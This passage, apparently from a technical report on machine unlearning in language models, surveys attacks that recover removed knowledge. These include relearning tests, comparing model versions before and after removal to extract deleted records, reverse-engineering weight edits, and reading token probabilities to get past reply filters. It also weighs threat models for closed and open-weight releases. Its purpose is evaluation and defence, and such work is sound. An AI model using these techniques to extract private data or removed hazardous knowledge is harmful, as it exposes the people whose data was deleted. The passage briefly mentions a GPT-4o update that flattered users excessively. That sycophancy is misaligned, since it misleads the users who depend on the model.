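A threat model that gives the attacker the weights also has to restrict the attacker's training data. Otherwise the attacker could teach the model Ana Ruiz's phone number. Suppose instead that the attacker trains the model on the phone numbers of a hundred strangers, which the developer also removed. Her number can't be inferred from theirs, so if the model then produces it far more often than chance, the model must have kept it.

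Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already built a test on this principle. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and had Llama 3 unlearn all of them. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on 628 of these facts, and the tester measured its accuracy on 157 others. To set the scale, Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same training:

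$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after training}}{\text{original model's accuracy after training}}.$$

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods when they lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. The rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates what the models kept. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, which counts as a recovery rate of 36%. With guessing removed, a recovery rate of 88% means that the model kept about 81% of the knowledge.

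Deeb and Roger also checked whether their attack taught the model the missing facts. They invented names and birth years and ran the attack on a model that had never seen them. The model got at most 31.2% of the held-out years right, so the attack had taught it little or nothing. They then taught a model the birth years and edited only the second half of its layers to hide some of them, which left the information in the first half. The attack raised accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%. It can therefore recover knowledge that is still in the model, although it might miss facts hidden one by one in different places.

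Birth years that a model had learned by fine-tuning were much easier to remove than facts from its original training. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, about what guessing would produce. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so its results may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for hazardous knowledge learned from the web.

The test works only for facts that are independent of one another. Coding skill and much of expert biology can't be split into independent parts, because practice on one problem helps with the next. A tester can still run the same attack on a model that never learned the subject and count only the difference between the two models' results, but if the knowledge is spread throughout the training data, this requires training a second model from scratch.

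## Comparing the model before and after removal

Even a model retrained without the forget set can help an attacker who also has the original, and a simple average shows how. Suppose a clinic publishes the average score of ten patients on a health questionnaire, which is 50. One patient asks the clinic to delete her data, so the clinic recalculates the average from the other nine and gets 48. The ten scores added up to 500 and the nine add up to 432, so her score was 68. In general, if $n$ people have the average $m$ and the $n-1$ who stay have the average $m'$, the missing value is

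$$x = nm - (n-1)m'.$$

The second average is exactly what the clinic would have published if she had never been a patient. Neither average alone reveals her score, but perfect removal let anyone who had written down the first average work it out.

The subtraction gives her exact score only if the averages are precise. If the clinic had rounded both averages to whole numbers, the attacker could only place her score between 58.5 and 77.5, and with more patients the range would be wider. A language model learns from far more than ten documents, and its outputs are not as simple as an average, so it isn't obvious that the attack would work on one.

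### Telling which record has gone

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, tested a modest version of the attack, in which the attacker only has to say which of two records the developer deleted:

1. The tester trains a model and shows the attacker two records from its training data.
2. The attacker queries the model.
3. The tester picks one of the two records at random, deletes it and retrains the model without it.
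4. The attacker queries the new model and guesses which record has gone.

The attacker has to tell which of two records was removed, so a random guess is right half the time. The attack measures the model's error on both records before and after removal and picks the one whose error rose more. This works because a model usually fits its training data a little better than other data, so its error on a record tends to rise when the record is no longer in the training set.

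The attack picked the right record 99.8% of the time for linear regression on small datasets of house prices and diabetes patients, and 80.4% and 72.2% of the time for neural networks on the same data. For neural network classifiers, the success rate ranged from 54.2% on a wine dataset to 92.9% on an iris flower dataset. Most of these datasets had only a few hundred records, so each record strongly influenced the model. But the attack also identified most deletions from image classifiers trained on 15,000 images or more, when the tester removed 100 images at once.

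The attacker in this game already has the record and learns only that the developer deleted it. Gao and colleagues also reconstructed deleted sentences from very simple language models, which predict each word from the one or two words before it. Suppose "has" occurs ten times in the training data, and "asthma" follows it only once, in the deleted sentence. After retraining, the probability of "asthma" after "has" falls from 10% to 0. A word that followed "has" three times in other sentences rises from 30% to 33%. The attacker queries every possible pair of words, keeps the pairs whose probability fell, and joins overlapping pairs into a sentence. This can recover the whole sentence, but these models do little more than count words, and a deletion wouldn't change a large language model's probabilities so cleanly.

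### Recovering a record from retrained weights

An attacker who has the weights can sometimes recover a record without having any of it beforehand. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, started with linear regression, which predicts a number such as income from a weighted sum of a person's features. Let $\beta^+$ be the weights of the model trained with a person's record, and $\beta^-$ the weights after full retraining without it. Then

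$$C(\beta^+ - \beta^-) = \alpha x,$$

where $x$ is the list of the person's features, $\alpha$ is a single unknown number, and the matrix $C$ describes how features vary together in the training data. The attacker doesn't have $C$ but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. Multiplying it by the difference in weights gives the deleted record up to its scale. Linear models usually include one feature that always equals 1, and this fixes the scale. For example, if the product is (20.4, 7.2, 0.6) and the features are age, years of schooling and the constant, the attacker divides by 0.6 and finds a 34-year-old with 12 years of schooling.

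On income data from a US census survey, the reconstruction was nearly perfect, while membership inference against the same kind of model did barely better than chance. The original model therefore revealed very little about the people in its training data, but the deletion request exposed the whole record of the person who made it.

For other kinds of model, the equation holds only approximately. The difference in weights then reflects the deleted record's gradient, which gives the direction in which training on the record would push the weights. Reconstructions from models that classified people by income were less accurate, but many still closely resembled the real records.

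The method suits models that reach nearly the same weights each time they train on the same data. A large neural network can reach quite different weights in two runs, so the difference between the weights of two retrained language models would mostly be random. Approximate unlearning is more vulnerable to this kind of attack because it starts from the original weights and changes them only slightly.

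### Why definitions based on retraining allow it

The definition of exact unlearning does not limit what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the old one, so the clinic's second average satisfies it. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a well-known weakness of every definition that perfect retraining satisfies, including most of the influential ones.

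They are more concerned about the people who don't ask for deletion. Suppose five people are 20, 31, 40, 52 and 67 years old, and a service publishes their median age, 40. The 52-year-old then asks to be deleted. With an even number of people, the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, now 31, so the deletion has revealed the age of someone who made no request.

Cohen and colleagues construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy, a guarantee that random noise makes the output almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. They prove that if the algorithm must also respond to deletions as retraining would, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of records the attacker needs grows with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

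The task is artificial. Some records are markers, and their number determines which statistical questions about the other records the algorithm has to answer. When the attacker deletes markers, the algorithm moves on to a new batch of questions. Together, the answers to these batches determine the data, although no single batch reveals much. The theorem proves only that the usual definitions don't rule out this behavior, and nothing suggests that language models behave this way.

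The paper proposes a different definition, under which the attacker must be able to use the first output and the deleted records to work out everything they see after the deletions. The clinic's average passes, because anyone who has the first average and the score of 68 can calculate the second. The definition thus protects the people who stay but allows the score of the patient who left to be disclosed, on the ground that people may choose to delete their data despite the risk. This does little for Ana Ruiz if she asks for deletion to keep her phone number private. Differential privacy can protect her too, if it covers the models before and after removal together. Gao and colleagues note that a strong enough version would provably prevent all their attacks, but would be less efficient and require more training data.

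### Extracting text after exact unlearning

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) carried out a comparison attack on language models in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a full dataset to get the original model, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model without a tenth of the data to get the unlearned model. This counts as exact unlearning if the pretrained model had never seen the removed text. The attack is easier than if the unlearned model had been retrained from scratch, because both models start from the same weights and differ only in their fine-tuning.

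The attack needs the token probabilities of both models. It treats the original model's probabilities for the next token, $p_{\text{before}}$, as a blend of the unlearned model's, $p_{\text{after}}$, and those of the removed text, $q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} \propto p_{\text{after}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; q^{\,\lambda}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, describes how thoroughly the original model learned the removed text. Solving for $q$ and writing $w$ for $1/\lambda$ gives the guidance formula, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

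$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}).$$

With $w = 1$ the formula returns the original model's probabilities. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever the removal changed. With $w = 2$, the score for each token is $p_{\text{before}}^2 / p_{\text{after}}$.

Suppose a model has unlearned a patient's record, and the attacker asks the versions from before and after unlearning to complete "The patient was diagnosed with". The table shows three possible words, and its last column is rescaled to add up to 100%.

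| Next word | Before removal | After removal | Score with $w = 2$ | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 62% |
| flu | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.320 | 22% |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 16% |

Each model on its own gives flu as the answer, but comparing the two gives asthma, because asthma's probability fell to a third while the other probabilities rose. In this example, any $w$ above about 1.22 gives the same result.

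The formula has a weakness with very rare tokens. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in a million before removal and one in ten trillion after. Its score is $10^{-12}/10^{-13} = 10$, which easily beats asthma. Wu and colleagues therefore keep a token $v$ only if the original model considers it reasonably likely compared with its own first choice:

$$p_{\text{before}}(v) \ge \gamma \max_u p_{\text{before}}(u).$$

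They set $\gamma$ to 0.00001. In the example this makes the cut-off 0.000004, which excludes the nonsense token.

They tested the attack on the news articles from MUSE and on 1,000 fictional medical records generated by Google's language model Gemini. They removed 100 of these records. The table gives the share of removed passages for which the output contained every word of the true continuation in the right order.

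| Removed text | Unlearned model alone | Original model alone | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The first column shows that guessing explains little of the extraction, since the unlearned model never saw the removed text and almost never reproduces it. Comparing the two models more than doubled extraction from Phi-1.5 but added only 5.4 points for Llama. On the medical data, the comparison recovered 21 records, while the original model alone gave 14. The gain was smaller when the original model had trained on the text for longer, presumably because that model already reproduces most of what the attacker wants.

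The attacker needs to know something about the removed text already. By default, Wu and colleagues supply the first half of each passage and test whether the attack produces the second half. For the medical case, they describe an attacker who knows details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit, as an insurer or a relative plausibly might. Someone who has no idea who is in the forget set can't start the attack. *TRACE*, which appeared later, reconstructs removed text without a known prefix, but it attacks approximate unlearning.

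The attack also gained less against approximate unlearning. On TOFU, the original Phi-1.5 model reproduced 7.0% of the answers. Comparing it with the retrained model raised this to 12.0%, but comparing it with models unlearned by NPO or gradient ascent gave only 7.3% to 9.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to damage from approximate unlearning, which makes the model worse at everything and so changes it in many ways unrelated to the forget set. This doesn't make approximate unlearning safer, because NPO leaves knowledge that other attacks can recover from the unlearned model alone.

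One defence added unrelated text during retraining, so that the two models would differ for other reasons too. Even when there was ten times as much of this text as in the forget set, extraction fell only slightly, and comparing the models still recovered much more than using the original alone. The other defence added random noise to each training step. Enough noise reduced extraction to about the level of the original model alone, but the unlearned model then did barely better on the retained text than the pretrained model had before any fine-tuning. Because both defences change only the unlearned model, an attacker can still query the original, so at best they remove the advantage of comparing the two.

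### Comparing weights and hidden states

An attacker who has the model's weights from before and after removal can see exactly which weights changed. This is most revealing when the developer used an editing method such as ROME or MEMIT, because the change then depends systematically on the edited facts. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, use this dependence to find out what the developer edited.

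ROME, which edits one fact at a time, shows the principle. Let $k$ be the hidden state the model computes for the subject of the fact, such as "Ana Ruiz", and let $r$ be the change in output that the edit is meant to cause. ROME adds to one weight matrix

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^{\top} C^{-1}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k},$$

where $C$ is a matrix of typical hidden-state statistics, which an attacker can estimate from public text. Multiplying by $C$ cancels $C^{-1}$ and leaves a matrix whose every row is a multiple of $k$. The attacker then runs a list of names through the original model and looks for the name whose hidden state points in the direction of $k$. MEMIT edits many facts at once, so the attacker recovers a set of directions and looks for the names that fit them best.

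Next, the attacker has to find the question whose answer was edited. An edit usually leaves the model with very little uncertainty about its new answer. The attacker therefore tries a list of question templates with each name and compares the model's uncertainty before and after the edit. The template with the largest relative fall in uncertainty is probably the right one. The attacker can then put that question to the original model, which still has the old answer.

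After MEMIT edited 100 facts in Llama 3, an attack using the weights identified 99% of the subjects, while a simpler attack that compared only the two models' logits identified 68%. With AlphaEdit, a related editing method, the figures were 99% and 45%. The final step, recovering the original answer, was less reliable. Across three models edited with MEMIT, the attacker's first guess was right for 32% to 35% of the CounterFact facts, and 20 guesses included the answer for 74% to 81%. The attacker must also start with lists that include the right names and templates, which is easier for celebrities than for private individuals.

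Sun and colleagues propose a defence that mixes the hidden states of unrelated decoy subjects into the edit. Without it, the 100 true subjects had an average rank of 50.8 in the attacker's list (50.5 would mean they filled the first 100 places). With a strong mix of decoys, their average rank fell to 394, and MEMIT's edits remained about as effective as before. An even stronger mix cut AlphaEdit's editing success rate from 94% to 46%.

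Ordinary approximate unlearning has a similar weakness. It changes the weights slightly, and the change is largely a mix of the gradients of the forget set and some retained data. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses this to attack image classifiers, then defends them by moving the weights in directions that hardly affect predictions on the retained data. Such directions exist because different weights can compute the same function. In many networks, for instance, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

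The benefit varied widely between the six unlearning methods tested. The attack's score was how often it ranked a forgotten image above one the model had never seen, so guessing would score 0.5. When the attacker had the model's weights from before and after removal, the defence reduced the score from 0.659 to 0.533 for one method but only from 0.938 to 0.907 for another. The first result cuts the attacker's advantage over guessing by 79%, although the paper reports about 92%. The experiments didn't include language models. A shift that leaves predictions unchanged would not affect the attack by Wu and colleagues, which compares only predictions.

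The audit of LUNAR compared attacks with and without the original weights. LUNAR changes only one weight matrix. The auditor subtracted the original matrix from the new one and found that the change lay almost entirely along one direction. When the auditor removed this direction from the hidden states, the model correctly answered 100% of the questions it was meant to forget on the first try.

The auditor then tried to find the direction using the unlearned model alone, by comparing the average hidden state at each of the 32 layers on questions the model refused with that on questions it answered. Layer 22, the layer LUNAR had changed, stood out. Removing the direction found there restored 45% of the answers. This direction was nearly identical to the one from the weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.988, so the original model added little information about where the block was. The gap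 between 45% and 100% may be due more to how each attack removed the direction than to the direction itself. Another attack on the unlearned model alone, which retrained it with rewards for correct answers, reached 60%, but it needed a way to check the answers.

Developers and auditors can also use this comparison to check for knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare hidden states from both models and count information about the forget set that appears in both as remaining knowledge. More of this shared information was associated with greater vulnerability to known reconstruction attacks. Like the trained probes, their measure needs a control model that was never taught the information.

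### How much the comparison adds

The LUNAR result of 100% is less alarming than it looks. An attacker with the original weights has no need to repair the unlearned model, since the original still answers the questions. What matters is how much the attacker gains from having the second model as well. If $R_{\text{original}}$ is the best recovery from the original model alone and $R_{\text{both}}$ the best from the two together, the gain is

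$$G = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{original}}.$$

$G$ can't be negative, because the attacker can ignore the unlearned model. For the same reason, no unlearning method can push $R_{\text{both}}$ below $R_{\text{original}}$. If the test allows an attacker who has the original model, and that model gives the answer when asked, every method fails, however well it works. A test that gives the attacker both checkpoints is therefore informative only if it reports $G$.

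Whether $G$ matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants hazardous knowledge and has the original model can simply ask it. Such an attacker would gain nothing useful from the methods of Łucki and colleagues, whose best attack on the RMU model only restored it to the original's level. A developer who wants to keep such knowledge from attackers has to keep the original model from them, and learns little about whether the unlearning worked from a comparison of the two models.

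The difference between the models could still help an attacker who doesn't know what to ask, because it may show what the developer considered dangerous. It can also help someone who wants the exact text of a technical document. On a collection of ordinary biology papers, Wu and colleagues raised Phi-1.5's exact extraction rate from 6.9% to 19.2%. But someone who wants to understand a subject rarely needs one document word for word, and the original model can explain the subject in many ways.

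A private record is different because it is usually one specific fact, which the original model may have learned only weakly. Suppose that, when asked for Ana Ruiz's phone number, the original model gives ten numbers a probability of 5% each. An attacker might have to call all ten. After Ana asks for deletion, nine of the numbers still have a probability of about 5%, but the tenth has fallen to 0.1%, so an attacker who compares the two models needs to call only that one. Ana's request has made her number easier for this attacker to find.

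The attacker may also not know whom to ask about. The original model contains millions of facts about people, with no sign of which ones someone wanted to hide until the removal marks them, as Sun and colleagues demonstrate. In some cases, the removal request itself is the secret. If a person who used a service for people in debt asks it to delete their file, an attacker who learns of the deletion also learns that the person had a file there.

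Comparing the two models helps an attacker little if the original already repeats the record reliably. An attacker who gets Ana's number from the original on the first try doesn't need the unlearned model. The comparison is most dangerous for records that the original has only partly memorized, which also look safest in a test of the original alone.

### Whether the attacker can have both

If providers overwrite the original model, as *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* assumes, few attackers will have both versions. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, also consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker can query only the final model. They add that approximate unlearning edits the original directly, so it produces no intermediate versions worth attacking.

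The objection holds for someone who first uses a service after the removal, but not for people who already saved the original model's outputs or downloaded its weights. *TRACE* also notes that providers often keep old versions for rollback, auditing and debugging.

How useful a saved output is depends on the attack. In the clinic example, the attacker needs only one saved number, the average from before the removal. To tell whether a provider deleted a particular record, the attacker needs the original model's predictions for that record and a few others. An attacker can easily collect either in advance, even by accident.

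The extraction rates in the table above assume that the attacker can query both models at every step. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker may have tried to extract the data before the removal and kept the logits, but these cover only the text the attacker tried at the time. If the original model's first choice was "flu", the attacker probably saved the probabilities of the words that follow "flu". If the comparison later points to "asthma", the attacker has no saved probabilities for what follows and has to continue with the unlearned model alone. Saved logits can therefore expose a diagnosis or a blood type, but they are much less useful for reconstructing a long record. An attacker who expects a removal could save several alternatives at each word, though the number of sequences to save multiplies quickly.

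Real updates also rarely consist of a single removal. A provider may change the training data, the safety training and the software at the same time, and each change shifts the probabilities. The defence with unrelated text suggests that modest extra changes give little protection, but Wu and colleagues did not test changes as large as those between successive commercial models. An attacker could partly correct for such shifts by asking the same question about many people and looking for the person whose answer changed most.

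Overwriting works best against attacks on the weights, because users of a hosted service never receive them. Attackers can't use the methods of Bertran and colleagues or Maheri and colleagues unless the weights leak. But overwriting doesn't always conceal what the provider removed. Au and colleagues identified most of the forgotten questions without access to the original model, by noting which ones the unlearned model refused to answer.

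## Which access level fits a closed service

A closed service runs a model on its provider's computers without releasing the weights. This rules out attackers who need the weights, but users may still be able to see token probabilities, fine-tune the model or use an older version. Most people who chat on a website can't do these things, but developers who call the model from their own software through an API sometimes can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed what they allow during 2026.

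### What users can do in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its main interfaces, a developer can request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and add a bias of up to 100, in either direction, to any token. With both, an attacker could work out the probability of almost any token. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, so that the model answers without first working through the problem. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run that way, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so their users get no probabilities. It's less clear which of these models accept a token bias, so a tester would have to try it on each.

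Google used to provide token probabilities for Gemini but stopped doing so in newer models. Dong (2025) announced the feature in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, claiming that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". A year later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models returned no probabilities, and was told this was intended for all the 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On December 1, 2026, Google began sending Gemini API requests for that model to a newer one, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

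Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the October 2026 version of the API for its Claude models no longer accepts a temperature or top-p setting. How much removed knowledge leaks can depend heavily on those settings, so a tester of such a service can concentrate on the values the provider has chosen. The document doesn't cover token probabilities, token bias or fine-tuning, which a tester would have to check separately.

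In May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. So if OpenAI removed knowledge from a base model, a customer's model tuned from the earlier version could still contain it.

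Other new features help an attacker. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a Decisions API that accepts up to 400 questions per request and returns answers in a fixed format. Someone with 400 candidate phone numbers for Ana Ruiz could ask the model about all of them in one request. The fixed format also resembles multiple choice, on which rejection tuning barely worked in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*.

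"Closed" is therefore better described by a list of features, each of which gives the user some kind of access:

| Feature | Access it gives |
|---|---|
| Text replies | Text-only |
| Token bias with text replies | Text-only, but enough to work out probabilities with many queries |
| Log-probabilities of the top tokens | Partial token-probability access |
| Fine-tuning service | Some control over the weights, without the ability to read them |
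| Old version still callable | Two-checkpoint access, as deep as both versions allow |

### How long the old version stays

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its current schedule allows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity.

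An attacker can usually compare two versions for longer than the notice period, because the provider releases the new version well before it announces the end of the old one. The dated version of GPT-5.1 is from November 2025, and GPT-5 remains callable until December 11, 2026, so the two overlap for nearly 13 months. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice, but in early December 2026 its customers could call six versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5.5. Amazon and Google also sell Claude on their own platforms, which have their own retirement dates.

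Google sometimes ends access much more abruptly. On October 8, 2026, it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon will also be redirected, after two weeks' notice. After a redirect, an attacker can no longer reach the old model, even though its name still works. An auditor who doesn't notice could compare the new model with itself and conclude that removal left no detectable difference. Google Cloud sets separate retirement dates. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and promised not to retire it there before October 2026.

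These are schedules for ordinary upgrades, which change too much besides the removed knowledge for a comparison attack to be easy. But an attacker who can still call the old version may be able to get the knowledge from it directly, without comparing versions.

Ending public access doesn't delete a model, either. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic repeats its commitment to preserve the weights of retired models and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. If it did, any knowledge it had removed from later versions would become available again, unless it also applied the removal or a filter to the old models.

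### The case for testing with text alone

If users see only text, a text-only test gives the attacker the same access as a real user. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* explicitly adopts this threat model with services like GPT in mind, and deliberately assumes a weak attacker. The unlearning methods it tested still failed, so a text-only test can be demanding enough to be useful. Outsiders such as journalists or regulators can also run one without the provider's help.

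A model can fail a test that assumes deeper access and still be adequate behind a closed service. Che and colleagues tested representation rerouting (RR), which redirects the hidden states that hazardous text produces. Their best prompt attack raised the RR model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 26% to only 28%, barely above guessing, while their best tampering attack raised it to 66%, near the original model's level. RMU did slightly worse than RR against prompts but better against tampering, so a provider that judged by tampering would choose RMU. For a service that offers no fine-tuning, RR looks like the better choice on this evidence, although five prompt attacks are a small sample of what users might try.

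Testing with text is cheap only if the claim is modest. Suppose attackers might put 5,000 queries to one question, and the provider wants at most a 1% chance that any reply contains the answer. The leak rate per query, $p$, then has to satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{5000} \le 0.01,$$

which gives about 1 in 500,000. A tester who can only sample needs around 1.5 million replies without a leak to be 95% confident of a rate that low, and that covers one wording. The provider's own testers can score the answer's probability directly, because they have the model. They may use more access than the attacker has in order to estimate what the attacker could get. For a model that reasons before it answers, though, the answer's probability depends on the reasoning, so they would still have to sample many times.

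### Filters outside the model

A closed service can also block an answer after the model has produced it. OpenAI runs classifiers while GPT-5.6 models generate text, checking for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and sometimes pauses the output for several seconds during the check. An attacker has to get the knowledge out of the model and then past the classifiers. A test of the service should therefore keep the classifiers on, because turning them off tests only the model.

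Only filters that the attacker can't switch off should count. OpenAI's interface has an optional moderation setting, which an attacker can leave off if they are the customer writing the software. A check that finishes after the user has received a phone number shouldn't count either, because it is too late to protect the number.

An attacker can also use token probabilities to get around a filter. A filter that checks only the reply will let "I don't know" through, but the list of alternative tokens returned with that reply may still contain the first digit of Ana's number. The provider has to filter that list too, or withhold it.

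Even a perfect filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so someone who obtained them would have the knowledge without the filter.

### The case for testing deeper

Che and colleagues argue for testing models with more access than users have, by analogy with safety engineering. Engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load, partly because they can't foresee everything that will happen to it. Testers likewise can't try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Weights can also leak, and some providers sell fine-tuning, so an attacker may be able to do more than prompt the model.

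There is a good case for a safety margin, but fine-tuning is an awkward way to provide one. Overloading a floor tests it with more of the same force it bears every day. Fine-tuning is a different operation from asking a question, and nobody knows how many training steps correspond to twice the expected load. A successful fine-tuning attack is a useful warning, but there may be no prompt that recovers the knowledge equally well.

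A closer equivalent to the engineers' margin is to assume more of what real attackers already have: more queries, more time and a better model to write the prompts. In the example above, a provider could plan for 50,000 queries instead of 5,000, which would lower the acceptable leak rate to about 1 in 5 million. The provider can defend or revise the number of queries as it learns how people use the service.

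Theft is a serious reason to test the weights, but unlearning helps against it only if the original model is harder to reach than the unlearned one. If the provider keeps both on the same system, the thief can take the original. The original would be harder to reach if, for example, it were in offline storage while the unlearned model ran in many data centers. A provider that relies on unlearning as protection against theft should test fine-tuning attacks on the unlearned weights and explain what protects the original.

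Insiders are a weaker reason to assume access to the weights than they first appear. An employee who can read the training data can look up Ana's number there. An employee who has the unlearned weights but neither the original model nor the data poses much the same risk as someone who steals those weights. If the service sells fine-tuning, attacks that use it belong in the ordinary test, because fine-tuning customers are users.

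For a closed service, whether the model passes should depend on tests that give attackers the same features as users and a generous budget. The provider should still run tests with deeper access and publish the results. A large gap between the two sets of results, as with RR, means that the service depends on keeping its weights secret, and the provider should know that before it adds fine-tuning or releases the weights.

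### Two claims a provider might make

The claim that users of a closed service cannot get the removed knowledge applies to the model with its filters and features over a particular period. The claim may stop being true when the provider adds a feature. Anyone making it also has to specify which users it covers, since OpenAI gives approved organizations access to specialized biology and security models that the public can't use.

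The claim that a model no longer contains some piece of knowledge is about its weights, so neither a filter nor any number of failed prompts can support it. The best available evidence comes from fine-tuning attacks that control for what the attack itself teaches the model, such as Deeb and Roger's test on unrelated facts.

Yan and colleagues treat prompt attacks and relearning as separate threat models for the same unlearned model. A provider can likewise publish one result for each claim instead of an average, which would not accurately describe either. The RR model, for example, would do well on the claim about users, at least against the five prompt attacks, but fail on the claim about the weights.

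### A service worked through

Suppose a provider removes Ana's number and some hazardous biology from its model and releases the new version on March 1. Users get text and the top five token probabilities, but they can't add a token bias or fine-tune. Users can still call the old version until September 1.

The test has to cover rephrased, translated and multiple-choice questions, long conversations, automated prompt search and repeated sampling, all with the filters on. It also has to cover what an attacker can learn from the five probabilities the service returns. In a four-option biology question, the letters A to D all fit among those five, so one query will often rank every option. For a phone number, the attacker can ask for a single digit and probably see half of the ten, then ask again with those five ruled out. The attack that looks for the least probable digit doesn't work here,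 because the service has no bias control.

Until September 1, the old version is the bigger problem, because an attacker can ask it directly for the biology or for Ana's number. If it gives several candidates for the number, even five probabilities help an attacker compare the two versions. A digit that is in the old list but not the new one has probably become less likely.

| Attacker | How long the test must allow for |
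|---|---|
| Sends prompts to the new version and reads the text | As long as the provider serves it |
| Also reads its top five probabilities | As long as the service returns them |
| Asks the old version directly | Six months, to September 1 |
| Queries both versions and compares them | Six months, to September 1 |
| Compares the new version with saved outputs of the old one | No end date |
| Fine-tunes the model or reads its hidden states | Not needed for the claim about users |

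The provider can't truthfully claim on March 1 that users can't get the knowledge if the old version still gives it to anyone who asks. It could wait until September to make the claim, retire the old version early, or put the same filter on both versions. The filter would disrupt customers least, but it has to cover the old version's probabilities as well as its text. If a partner's cloud platform keeps the old version for a year, attackers who need that version can use it there for that long.

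## Which access level fits an open-weight release

A provider that finds a leak in a closed service can add a filter, withdraw a feature or retire the model. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could take down its own copy of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025, but nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month.

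Anyone who downloads the weights has every kind of access to the model. They can sample as often as their hardware allows, read all the token probabilities, apply the logit lens at any layer and fine-tune on whatever they like. They can also switch off any filter that came with the model. Because they can keep the weights indefinitely, the model also has to withstand attacks invented after its release.

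People modify published models and share them on a large scale. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Removing a model's refusals is, however, easier than recovering knowledge it has lost.

### What else the developer has published

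An attacker always has the weights of an open-weight model. They also have the original model, from before the knowledge was removed, if the developer released it earlier or at the same time.

If a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge from a model before its only public release and keeps the original private, the right standard is weight access to the unlearned model. The test should include fine-tuning, pruning and changes to the hidden states, but it can leave out attacks that need both models. This standard fits only if outsiders never used the original. Casper and colleagues discuss staged releases, in which a small group tries a model before everyone else gets it. If that group tries the original, some members may save its outputs, so the developer should remove the knowledge before the trial starts.

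Suppose the developer published the original in January and replaces it with an unlearned version in June. The January copies still work, and anyone who wants the removed biology can get it from one of them. A test of the June version therefore has to assume that the attacker has both versions, which is two-checkpoint access. The update can still help, because a company that runs the model in a product can switch to the June version and stop showing customers the removed material. For a private fact such as Ana Ruiz's phone number, the update may do harm, because comparing the two versions can identify her number among several candidates. The developer should measure that risk before publishing the update.

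Many developers also release a base model, which has learned only to continue text, alongside the chat model trained from it. If the developer removes the biology knowledge from the chat model alone, an attacker will download the base model instead. A few solved questions in the prompt can get the base model to answer, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations turns it into a chat model. The removal then protects little, however well the chat model resists tampering. To avoid this, the developer has to remove the knowledge from the base model before training the chat model from it.

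In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept dangerous biology out of their models' training data, but also published an unfiltered model so that other researchers could compare it with the protected ones. Their models are weaker than other open models of similar size, but a developer who did the same with a leading model would give away the knowledge that the filtering was meant to withhold.

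### How developers and researchers test open models

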